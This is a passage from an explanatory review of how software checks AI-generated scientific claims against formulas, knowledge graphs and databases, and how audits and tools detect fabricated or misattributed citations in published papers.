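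The first term is the rate of errors that survive the check, and the second is the rate of errors that the check creates. For formulas, *e*<sub>0</sub> was 0.22, *d* was 0.82 and *r* was 0.97, so the first term is 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. Models usually accepted the reference value once they had it, and *r* was between 0.80 and 0.97 for every kind of claim. Detection varied far more, and the program caught only 19% of the errors in formation energy, which is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The error rate for those claims fell only from 31% to 24%.

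Detection can fail for trivial reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the program corrected almost none of them because the model wrote formulas with subscript characters that the program's text patterns didn't match. The program also has to match compound names as whole words, or it would find "benzene" inside "nitrobenzene" and check the wrong compound.

A correct formula also doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. On 52 tasks such as working out a molar mass, accuracy was 80% when the program checked only the formula and 83% when it checked nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose to 90% when the program also calculated the final quantity from the verified formula and compared it with the model's answer.

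### Knowledge graphs and logical rules

Many biomedical claims describe a relationship between two things, such as "albendazole treats lymphatic filariasis", and a knowledge graph stores facts in that form. In *TripleCheck*, González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) built a system that checks answers against a private graph at the drug company Novo Nordisk. Software filled the graph with relationships from papers, patents, clinical trials and other sources.

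TripleCheck checks answers from retrieval-augmented generation, so it can compare each claim with the retrieved documents as well as a knowledge graph. GPT-4.1 and a separate extraction program split the answer into triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. The sentence "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases blood levels of homocysteine, which is a risk factor for heart disease" gives two triples. The system expands abbreviations and matches each entity to an identifier in the graph. If the graph has no matching link, the system looks for documents that mention both entities and has a language model judge whether they support the claim.

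The verdict shows whether the documents, the graph, both or neither support a triple, and a separate flag marks contradictions. A triple without support may be false, but it may also be a new finding or a fact missing from the graph. TripleCheck shows these labels to the user without changing the answer.

The team tested it on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that annotators have labelled as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. It reached an F1 score of 0.70, while the best older model in the same comparison scored 0.79. F1 combines the share of a system's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The score is a poor measure of the graph, because a claim counted as supported only if the retrieved text supported it. However, about 10% of the claims that SciFact lists as unsupported or contradicted did have support in the graph, including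 the well-known link between vitamin B12 and homocysteine, so a check against the retrieved documents alone would have wrongly flagged them.

One biomedical researcher reviewed 30 examples. When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher assumed the document search had missed something and still trusted the claim. This may place too much trust in a graph compiled by software.

Logical rules offer stricter control over structured facts. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe HAIMEDA, a system for writing damage reports on medical devices. It compares the text with the case file, but the same rules could work with a database. One rule runs before the model writes anything. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", it requires

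$$(\text{type} \land \text{serial number} \land \text{category}) \lor (\text{category} \land \text{damage} \land \text{party})$$

If the file satisfies neither half of the rule, the system doesn't call the model, which makes the rule a hard guardrail. Once the model has written its text, the program compares dates, numbers and identifiers with the file. It accepts 03.11.2024 as the same date as 2024-11-03, but it flags the device number BF-1HTJO because the original ends in a zero instead of the letter O. In tests with planted errors, the program caught 83% of false structured values and 72% of false statements in free text, where it has to rely on similarity of meaning.

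*Crystalyse* (2025), an AI agent for designing materials, requires every material property in its text to match, to within 0.001, a value that one of its calculation tools returned. This rule should stop the model from making up a formation energy, but a wrong value from a tool would still pass.

### When the database has no entry

An earlier version of the *GeneAgent* paper (2024) examines three of the system's poor answers. In one case, the list contained six genes, including EGFR, the gene for a receptor that passes on growth signals. The correct name was negative regulation of EGFR, and GPT-4 came close with "EGFR Signaling Pathway Regulation". The databases returned mostly diseases, such as endometrial and prostate cancer. The module rejected the name because the data did not directly support it, and GeneAgent's final answer was "Cell Proliferation and Adhesion Regulation". The similarity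 to the correct name dropped from 0.739 to 0.470.

In the second case, the correct name was androgen response, and GPT-4 proposed "Prostate Cancer Progression". The name passed the first check, but the module then reported that it could not fully verify KLK2 and KLK3 as markers of prostate cancer, although KLK3 is the gene for PSA, the protein that doctors measure in the standard blood test for the disease. GeneAgent changed the name to "Cytoplasmic Protein Interaction and Regulation", and the similarity to the correct name fell from 0.615 to 0.384.

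In the third failure, by contrast, the module supported "Catecholamine Biosynthesis" for three genes involved in the response to a class of insecticides, even though only two of the three belong to that process.

In the first two cases the module treated a lack of evidence as evidence against the claim. None of its three labels meant "not found", so it could label a good name as refuted. Wang and colleagues attribute these rejections to the limited scale of the databases and suggest adding more databases.

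More databases would help, but the gaps are large. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* that 84% of human protein-coding genes have at least one reviewed annotation, meaning a recorded link between the gene and a function. Only 47% have one for each of the three things Gene Ontology describes: what the gene's product does, where in the cell it does it and which process it serves. Average coverage is 78% for vertebrates, 49% for bacteria, 43% for plants and 35% for archaea, a group of single-celled organisms. Even these figures overstate how useful the database is for checking claims, because a gene counts as covered once it has a single annotation. Reactome, a database of human molecular pathways, holds about 16,000 reactions, which Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* is only a fraction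 of human physiology.

The simplest remedy is to distinguish "not found" from "refuted". TripleCheck does this, and so does the checker in *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which evaluates errors by scientific AI agents. That checker prompts a language model to use only the evidence it receives and to call a claim "unverifiable" if that evidence does not address it. If the evidence contradicts any part of a claim, the claim is labeled "refuted", even if the evidence supports another part.

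To illustrate what the extra verdict achieves, suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. The database contains 80% of the correct claims and directly contradicts 40 of the wrong ones.

| Verdict | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0 | 720 | 0% |
| Refuted | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Not found | 60 | 180 | 25% |

A system that merged the last two rows would reject 280 claims, nearly two thirds of them correct. With separate verdicts, it can block the 40 refuted claims and send the other 240 to a person. If the database contained only 40% of the correct claims, as might happen with a little-studied plant, 600 claims would be marked "not found" and 10% of them would be wrong. That is the same as the base rate, so the reviewer would learn nothing from the verdict about whether a claim was wrong.

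### When the entry is wrong

Laboratories have tested only a small fraction of the genes in databases. For most of the others, software assigns a function, often by copying it from a similar gene. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) quotes figures from 2017 for UniProt, the main protein database, which classified about 214,000 proteins as particular enzymes but had experimental evidence for only about 7,000 of those labels. An early mistake can spread when software copies a label that was itself copied. A 1990s misreading of one enzyme's function persisted in databases and papers for more than 20 years.

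Measured error rates vary widely. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) chose 122 representative proteins from one class of enzymes and tested in the laboratory whether they did what the database BRENDA listed. They inferred that at least 78% of the entries in the class were wrong, a rate that can't be applied to the whole database.

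Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) made an older and broader estimate for Gene Ontology in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*. They added artificial errors to the data and used the effect on matches between similar sequences to estimate how many errors were already there. The estimated error rate of curated annotations in 2006 was 28–30% overall, 49% for annotations that curators had inferred from sequence similarity, and 13–18% for the others. Gene Ontology has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its current quality, but the gap between the two kinds of evidence probably still matters.

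*Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures for bacteria, comparing the entries for ten genomes before and after curators had worked through the published experiments. The curators changed the names of about a quarter of the proteins. Roughly half of these changes were only stylistic, but on average the curators recorded a new or corrected function for 13% of the proteins in a genome (range 5.3% to 22.7%). Some of these changes filled a gap rather than correcting an error, as when a "hypothetical protein" was assigned a function. However, the curators could normally correct only proteins that someone had studied.

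Materials databases have similar problems. Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals that chemists hope to use to capture carbon dioxide. Many computer searches for good ones draw on a collection called CoRE MOF, but about 46% of its structures have severe errors such as missing atoms or wrong charges, according to *Identification of Metal–Organic Frameworks for near Practical Energy Limit CO2 Capture*. Rules can find many of these faults. In the 2014 version of the collection, 11.8% of structures failed the geometry test of the program in *MOFChecker*, and 32.5% failed its charge test. People who inspected samples by hand agreed with the program on 97.5% of the structures it had passed and 92% of those it had failed.

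At these error rates, when a model and a database disagree, the database may be the one that is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of protein functions (an invented figure) and the database is wrong about 13%, with independent errors. When exactly one of them is wrong, it will be the database about three quarters of the time. But the errors may not be independent, since models learn from text that repeats what databases contain. If the same false claim is in both the model and the database, the check would count it as supported.

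One remedy is to check the evidence behind an entry. Gene Ontology marks whether an annotation is based on an experiment or an inference, and UniProt separates entries reviewed by curators from those produced by software. A checker could count only experiments or reviewed entries as support, but many more claims would then come back as not found. AI agents could also search the database for mistakes. In *BioKGBench* (2024), such a search found over 90 factual errors in a widely used biomedical knowledge graph, but the agents of the time did poorly on the benchmark overall.

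Text and data from AI models could make the problem worse if they enter databases without a label, because a checker might then compare one model's claim with another model's unverified output. Pop and colleagues warned in 2025 that no software could reliably recognise computer-generated data, which leaves databases dependent on the honesty and care of the people who submit entries. InterPro, a database of protein families, prominently labels its summaries written by language models.

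### Retracted and outdated work

A database may also contain results from papers that journals have since retracted. When the Reactome team compared its 39,806 references with lists of retractions, it found 62 retracted papers and judged 51 of them unusable. It then reviewed 90 affected reactions, revised 66 and removed 18. Ragueneau and colleagues credit the low numbers to Reactome's policies of citing a small set of authoritative papers for each process and, where possible, relying on at least two independent expert views.

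Databases that try to collect everything draw on a larger share of retracted articles. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that in October 2021, miRTarBase, which records the targets of small regulatory RNAs, drew on 116 retracted articles out of 8,660. A related database of diseases drew on 251 out of 19,281. Both shares are about 1.3%, roughly eight times Reactome's, and both databases treated the retracted results like any others. GeneAgent uses miRTarBase as one of its 18 sources.

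A language model cannot replace a list of retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models, which had no web access, classified the article as not retracted. Literature databases also differ in how well they mark retractions. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* followed 150 retracted articles and found a retraction label on all of them in PubMed, on 73 of the 146 in Scopus and on 82 of the 138 in Web of Science.

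Many unreliable papers never appear on a list of retractions. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* found 712 articles that misidentified the genetic sequences used in their experiments. Journals had retracted only 11 of them. Five databases that automatically extract gene facts from papers each contained some of these articles, ranging from 1 to 207.

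Deleting a bad entry can make a rejected claim look like one that was never reviewed. *The Confidence Information Ontology*, a proposal for recording how far to trust an annotation, notes that Gene Ontology kept no trace of an annotation it had withdrawn after a retraction. Someone who found the original paper might conclude that curators had not reviewed it yet. An automatic checker would likewise return "not found" for the claim. The proposal would keep such entries and label them "rejected", which would let a checker refute the claim.

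Some findings become outdated without being retracted. *PomBase*, a paper describing the fission yeast database, reports that later research may gradually show that an old experiment was over-interpreted, but scientists rarely publish an explicit correction. The database's curators look for such cases by reviewing old annotations whenever they add newer papers.

A database's vocabulary also changes. Over about three years, Gene Ontology removed 4,173 terms, about 10% of the total, and added 768. Many of the removals reorganized the vocabulary without rejecting any biology. For example, "histone H2A acetylation" is no longer listed as a biological process because curators now regard it as a molecular function. A true claim written in the old terms may therefore fail to match. Aleksander and colleagues ask users to cite the release they used, and a verification report should do the same. GeneAgent's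 Enrichr libraries were dated 2019 to 2022, so that part of the check missed anything curators added later.

### Disputed values and new findings

Two correct sources can disagree because they report different quantities. Polat and colleagues found this with band gaps, which largely determine how well a material conducts electricity. The Materials Project lists calculated gaps, and its method puts them 1 to 2 electronvolts below the measured values. Language models usually give the measured value. A simple comparison with the database flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct measured values. A system that changed those 107 answers to match the database would have made them worse.

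GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 got all 35 physical constants right on their own, but their accuracy fell to 94.3% and 97.1% after the database check. The team traced the drop to a reference value for the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which is used to calculate the entropy of gases and depends on a standard pressure. The reference value followed an older convention for that pressure. When the team corrected the value, the drop disappeared for both models. For quantities with more than one accepted standard, the team recommends accepting a value that matches any documented standard.

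Scientific disputes are harder to settle this way. Reactome aims to describe the current expert consensus, which is sensible for a reference work but leaves out the minority view. If the consensus later turns out to be wrong, the check will have favoured the wrong side. Gene Ontology can show some conflicts because it can record that a gene does not have a certain function. TripleCheck marks a claim as possibly contested when its graph contradicts the claim. None of these projects reports how often its database gives only one side of an open question.

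The database is most likely to mislead a checker about new findings, which have no entry yet. GeneAgent's tests don't measure how it would treat such findings, because they score an answer by how closely it matches a name experts have already assigned. But Gene Ontology archives its old releases, so someone could run a checker on a release from several years ago and count the rejected findings that later experiments confirmed.

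For now, a database can check the known parts of a new claim, such as whether the genes have the functions the argument relies on. González and colleagues suggest that researchers could also search the unsupported claims for hypotheses worth testing. Those claims will include fabrications as well as good ideas, and it takes a specialist or an experiment to tell them apart.

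## Can software tell whether a cited paper exists?

Software can usually confirm that a cited paper exists, because most published papers have a record in at least one large public index. Showing that a paper does not exist is much harder, because a search can fail if the paper was invented, if the index lacks it, or if the software misread the reference.

### How a reference check works

A checker first splits the reference into authors, title, year, journal and any identifier. The most common identifiers are the DOI, a permanent code that publishers register with Crossref or a similar body, and the PubMed identifier, the number of a record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. If the reference has an identifier, the checker fetches the record behind it. Otherwise it searches for the title, usually in Crossref, PubMed, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar (the last two are free indexes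 that cover all fields). It then compares the authors, title, year and journal with those in the record and sends doubtful cases to a person.

The comparison is necessary because a real identifier can belong to the wrong paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) shows a published reference to a supposed preprint on arXiv, the site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. The identifier in the reference ended in 12345 and led to a different paper.

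Finding a paper with the cited title isn't enough to verify a reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reproduces two references from a 2025 paper on computing education. One is to "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on page 36 of a conference volume. No paper has that title, and no article in the volume begins on that page. The other reference gives the title of a real paper but the wrong year, and lists as authors three people who didn't write it. A title search would catch the first reference but miss the errors in the second.

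Titles in reference lists often contain small errors, so checkers accept near matches. Sakai and colleagues scored the similarity of two titles, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, as

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here *d* is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and the denominator is the length of the longer title. A match required a score of at least 0.9. A 60-character title can have six wrong characters and still match, but if a ten-character word is missing, the score drops to 0.83 and the search fails.

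### Why a failed match proves little

Sakai and colleagues ran this kind of search on 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They focused on references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own archive, where nearly every real paper should have a record. Even so, 4,104 references in 2,950 papers had no match. The team then searched for these by hand, moving on to the next paper once they had confirmed one made-up reference. They found one in only 295 of the 2,950 papers. The number of unmatched references in a paper was a good predictor of whether it contained a made-up one.

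| Unmatched references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 86% |

Parsing errors and odd formatting tend to affect one or two references in a list, so several unmatched references in the same paper are more suspicious. Sakai and colleagues recommend a closer look at papers with three or four. But checking only papers with four or more would have found 59 of the 295 affected papers, because most had only one or two.

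Parsing causes many of the failures. GROBID, a widely used parsing program, sometimes extracted only about ten references from papers with 50, because it failed to follow lists that ran over several pages. The team first had to isolate the reference lists with another program.

The index can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose author lists seemed to disagree with the records of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research. In 229 cases, the largest group, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data about it was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variants. The team found 225 real problems with author lists, mostly missing names. They called a reference "hallucinated" only if it had verifiably false details and repeated manual searches couldn't match it to any valid publication. They confirmed three such references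 in the 2025 proceedings of the field's Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

### Estimating inventions without identifying them

These difficulties grow with scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), and from PubMed Central, a free archive of published biomedical papers.

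The first title search, in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the remaining entries weren't academic works, so the team used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find and remove those. That cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with cleaner titles cut it to 1.54%, and the team looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

At the scale of this audit, 1.54% is still about 1.7 million references, far too many to check by hand. Some references had also gone unmatched in every year before chatbots were common, because of formatting faults and gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label any single reference as invented. They measured the unmatched share before language models came into wide use, *u*<sub>0</sub>, and treated any later rise as a sign of invention. In simplified form, for a period with *N* references and an unmatched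 share *u*, the estimate is

$$\text{invented references} \approx (u - u_0)\,N$$

Suppose (with invented figures) that the share of unmatched references rises from 1.0% to 1.4%. Out of a million references, 14,000 would be unmatched, and the estimate would attribute 4,000 of them to language models. It can't show which 4,000, so an editor couldn't use it to reject a paper.

The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the estimated excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If those trends held to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

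This method depends on the old error rate staying the same. If authors have started citing more real works that the indexes miss, it will count those works as invented. But the audit only looked for titles that don't exist, so it missed references, like the one in the computing education paper, that combined a real title with false authors. Zhao and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound. They also found that invented references were more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. This supports their explanation for the rise, but it can't show what caused any one invented reference.

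Invented references usually make up a small fraction of a paper's reference list. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader who checks a few references from a paper in the first group will probably find that they are all real.

Existing screening didn't remove many invented references. By August 2025, submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted. Yet an estimated 78.8% of invented references got through, because the moderators don't audit reference lists and accept far more papers than they reject. Zhao and colleagues also found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review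 and editing.

### The *Lancet* audit

An AI tool inserted an invented source into the work of Maxim Topaz, who develops medical AI at Columbia University, according to Fortune (2026). Topaz and his colleagues then audited the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

Their system started from identifiers instead of titles. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the procedure. For each reference with an identifier, the system fetched the record from PubMed and Crossref and compared it with the printed details. When they disagreed, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference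 as fabricated if the title appeared in none of the four. If the title existed but the identifier belonged to something else, it recorded an ordinary reference error.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues' estimate, this procedure identifies individual fabricated references. It found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references the system checked were fabricated. Each fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors, so checking whether the authors exist would not have exposed the fabrications.

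The system's precision was 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it flagged as fabricated really were. According to Practical Neurology, the validation did not estimate recall, so the share of all fabricated references that the system found is unknown.

The *Lancet* audit probably missed a great many invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the audit found in more than three years. Of its 125.6 million references, the *Lancet* team could check only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it will usually be among the 23% left out, unless someone attached another paper's number. That exclusion is the most likely reason for the gap, although Zhao and colleagues' figure may also include some real works that no index covers.

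Neither audit proves that a language model wrote a particular reference. The *Lancet* team lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes.

### Inventions that enter the index

Looking up a cited paper in an index can wrongly confirm that it exists, because invented papers can acquire entries. When Google Scholar finds a work in a reference list but can't find the work itself, it may still create an entry for it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for works that were never published, in all four collections they examined.

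Their own procedure has this weakness. In the last step, they counted a title as real if Google Scholar returned a clear match or if several papers had cited it. The rule makes sense for old books and obscure reports, which often appear online only as citations. But if two or three authors copy the same invented reference, it will pass. This lowers the estimate of fabricated references and makes the fake look more credible to the next author who searches for it.

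According to HealthDay, Topaz said that other papers were already citing some of the 18 fabricated references in one paper. Sakai and colleagues suggest that some authors pick up fabricated references from Google Scholar or reference-management software without asking a chatbot for a source. A stricter checker could accept a title only if an index leads to the work itself or to a publisher's record of it. This would raise more false alarms for old and obscure works, which a librarian would then have to trace.

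### Five tools and the base rate

Anyone can now run a reference checker, and several are free. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and judged 33 problematic.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
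|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalRef did no better than chance, since it flagged good references about as often as problematic ones. Its PDF reader is designed for the page layout of one family of conferences, which may explain part of the result. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

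Almost a third of the references in this test were problematic, far more than in ordinary papers, where very few are. Suppose RefChecker checks 10,000 references, of which 40 are invented (close to Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv), and performs as it did in the test.

| | Invented | Real | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 5,050 | 5,089 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 4,910 | 4,911 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

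The tool raises about 5,100 flags, and about 39 of them are right. A person would have to look up roughly 130 flagged references to find one invented reference. Switching to HalluCiteChecker, the tool with the fewest false alarms, hardly helps. It would raise about 2,800 flags, but only 22 would be right, again about one in 130.

The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. With only 71 good references, chance alone means that RefChecker's true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 62%. Even at 39%, it would raise nearly 4,000 flags.

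"Problematic" also covered more than invented papers. It included wrong titles, mismatched authors or journals, faulty DOIs and mistakes about whether a paper had been published. The test therefore can't show how many invented papers a tool would catch, and the 39 in the table is only a rough guide.

Better matching can greatly reduce false alarms. If a checker with the same detection rate flagged only 1% of good references, it would raise about 140 flags on the 10,000 references, and 39 of them would be correct. A rate this low is achievable in well-indexed fields. Sakai and colleagues' search flagged 0.55% of all the references in the conference papers they checked, although it ignored references to works from outside the field's usual archives. Lowering the false alarm rate from 51% to 1% helps the reviewer far more than raising the detection rate from 97% to 100%, which would add only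 one correct flag.

Operators can also sort flags by cause. A reference with no match in any index deserves more attention than one whose year differs, because a different year may only mean that the authors cited the preprint and the index lists the journal version.

### What conferences and arXiv do

Failed lookups are so often false alarms that they can't safely serve as a hard guardrail on their own. Conferences that reject papers for invented references generally have a person review the software's results before deciding.

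The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, used software to flag suspect references in the final versions of papers they had already accepted. Senior organisers then checked every flagged reference to confirm that the cited work did not exist. They rejected more than 100 accepted papers, and the conference later decided that these must go through the normal resubmission process. Reviewers had already caught many invented references at an earlier stage, so this count covers only papers that had passed peer review.

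EMNLP 2026, a natural language processing conference, planned to use GPTZero's software to check every reference in every submitted paper. GPTZero announced that senior members of the programme committee would verify the references the software flagged. A paper with one unverifiable reference could be rejected, and its authors could be barred from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats invented references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them.

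arXiv announced a tougher penalty in May 2026. Authors who post a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover comments, can lose the right to submit for a year. The penalty is not automatic, because moderators have to act on each case first, as Analytics Insight reports. CERN Courier (2026) adds details from arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. A detection program identifies suspect papers, and readers can report those that it misses. After the year is up, arXiv may require some authors to get their papers through peer review first, typically for three papers, before it lifts all restrictions.

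The penalty addresses carelessness more directly than detection. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity specialists welcomed it but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The number of papers is a large part of the problem. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each author only two submissions a month, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), citing *Nature*. It still received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At about 30 references per paper, the average for arXiv in Zhao and colleagues' data, those papers would contain more than 1.2 million references. Even a checker that flagged only 1% of good references would raise about 12,500 false alarms a month, and somebody would have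 to pay to resolve them.

### Correction or retraction

Journals disagree about what to do with a paper that contains an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argue for retraction in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they hold authors responsible for a paper's entire content and expect retractions to make others check more carefully. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties based on an invented reference alone, because the author may have copied it in good faith. They would rather give authors tools to check their reference lists before submission.

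The disagreement is about what an invented reference implies about the rest of the paper. At a minimum, it usually means that the authors cited something they hadn't read. That is a serious fault in a review article, whose conclusions come from its sources. It is weaker evidence against a laboratory result, which may be sound even if a background sentence has a bad citation. The *Lancet* team takes a middle position and recommends corrections, or retractions where the fabricated references undermine a paper's conclusions.

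In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary about the ageing brain that it had published nine months earlier. The authors seem to have started from the right papers. According to 李 and 梅 (2026) in *谁的锅？*, a Chinese-language account of the case, the authors had a list of PubMed identifiers and used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to turn them into formatted references. They didn't check the output. The commentary listed more than ten references, most of which could not be found in public databases. The authors had also used AI to generate a figure, which broke another of the journal's rules.

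A plain lookup would have avoided the bad references. Each PubMed identifier leads to one record that lists the authors, title, journal and year, and ordinary reference software can format that record without a language model. Copilot's output looked like the result of a lookup, but the details did not match the records. If the journal had compared the printed references with the indexes before publication, it could have caught the mistake using the *Lancet* team's method.

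Many journals now have some way to check whether a cited paper exists. Li and Mei relay statements that publishers made to the news site STAT. The *Science* journals said they used automated checks and had so far found no invented references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also had tools to verify citations, while the publisher PLOS was still looking for a suitable one. None of these statements included a detection rate. Papers already in print get much less attention. When the *Lancet* audit appeared, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers in which it found fabricated references.

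### Letting code write the reference list

Many references don't need to be checked afterwards if the model never writes them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes how academic search tools can do this with retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches an index and gives each record it finds a label, such as R1 or R2. The model drafts its answer using only these labels in place of references. A script then confirms that every label in the draft belongs to a retrieved record and prompts the model to try again if one doesn't. Ordinary code then replaces the labels with references taken from the index.

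The label test can work as a hard guardrail because it is very unlikely to raise false alarms. The script compares each label with a short list the system made itself, so it doesn't have to handle misspelled titles, missing records or badly parsed PDFs.

Tay used an independent checker to test 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. The checker matched 93, though 14 of those had minor errors such as a different year, and flagged the other seven as suspicious. All seven were real papers with faulty or incomplete records. The test was informal, but it illustrates the extreme case of the base-rate problem, in which no references are invented and every flag is therefore a false alarm.

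If most researchers switch to such tools, invented references should become rare. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran a headline suggesting that they "may be a thing of the past". The large audits can't confirm this because their newest data come from February 2026, when the rate was still rising. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references kept increasing through 2025 even as search-based tools spread. They suggest that AI research assistants that collect citations automatically may have contributed to the rise, so web access doesn't keep invented references out of a paper unless code also controls what goes into the reference list.

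The label test can't detect an invented paper that already has an entry in the index. It also doesn't stop a model from attaching a real paper's label to a claim the paper doesn't support.

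## Does the cited source say what the text claims?

A text can cite a real paper correctly but attribute to it a finding that it does not contain. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise an article he had co-written, which, according to the summary, proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The article is a qualitative study of poems about environmental change written by members of two community groups. It does not cover memory or contain the 27% figure. Checking an index would have confirmed that the article exists without revealing the error, which Illingworth noticed only because the work was his own.

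Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. An existence check compares a few short fields with a record that is usually free to read. A support check requires finding the right passage in the paper, which may be behind a paywall, and working out what it means. Support is also often a matter of degree. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. For example, a small, old study may support a sentence exactly but still be a poor reason to change a treatment.

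Fabricated references now seem to be a small part of the problem for models that search the web. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a test by Shin and colleagues in which three models wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics. Problematic references made up 11.5% of the total for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were fabrications, while in 77% a valid PubMed identifier led to a different article. The summary presents this as a shift towards citing real papers for claims that don't appear in them, but an ordinary reference check can find a wrong identifier without judging whether the article supports the claim. Shin and colleagues' automated checker caught 60 of 62 problematic references in a sample of 270, which is an excellent result for checking references but doesn't show how well software can judge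 that support.

### From a sentence to a verdict

A support checker first splits the text into claims. *FactReview* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, instructs a model to separate statements whose parts need different evidence and to keep the conditions that limit each one. If a checker shortens "the drug lowers blood pressure in older men" to "the drug lowers blood pressure", it will test a claim the text doesn't make and may raise a false alarm.

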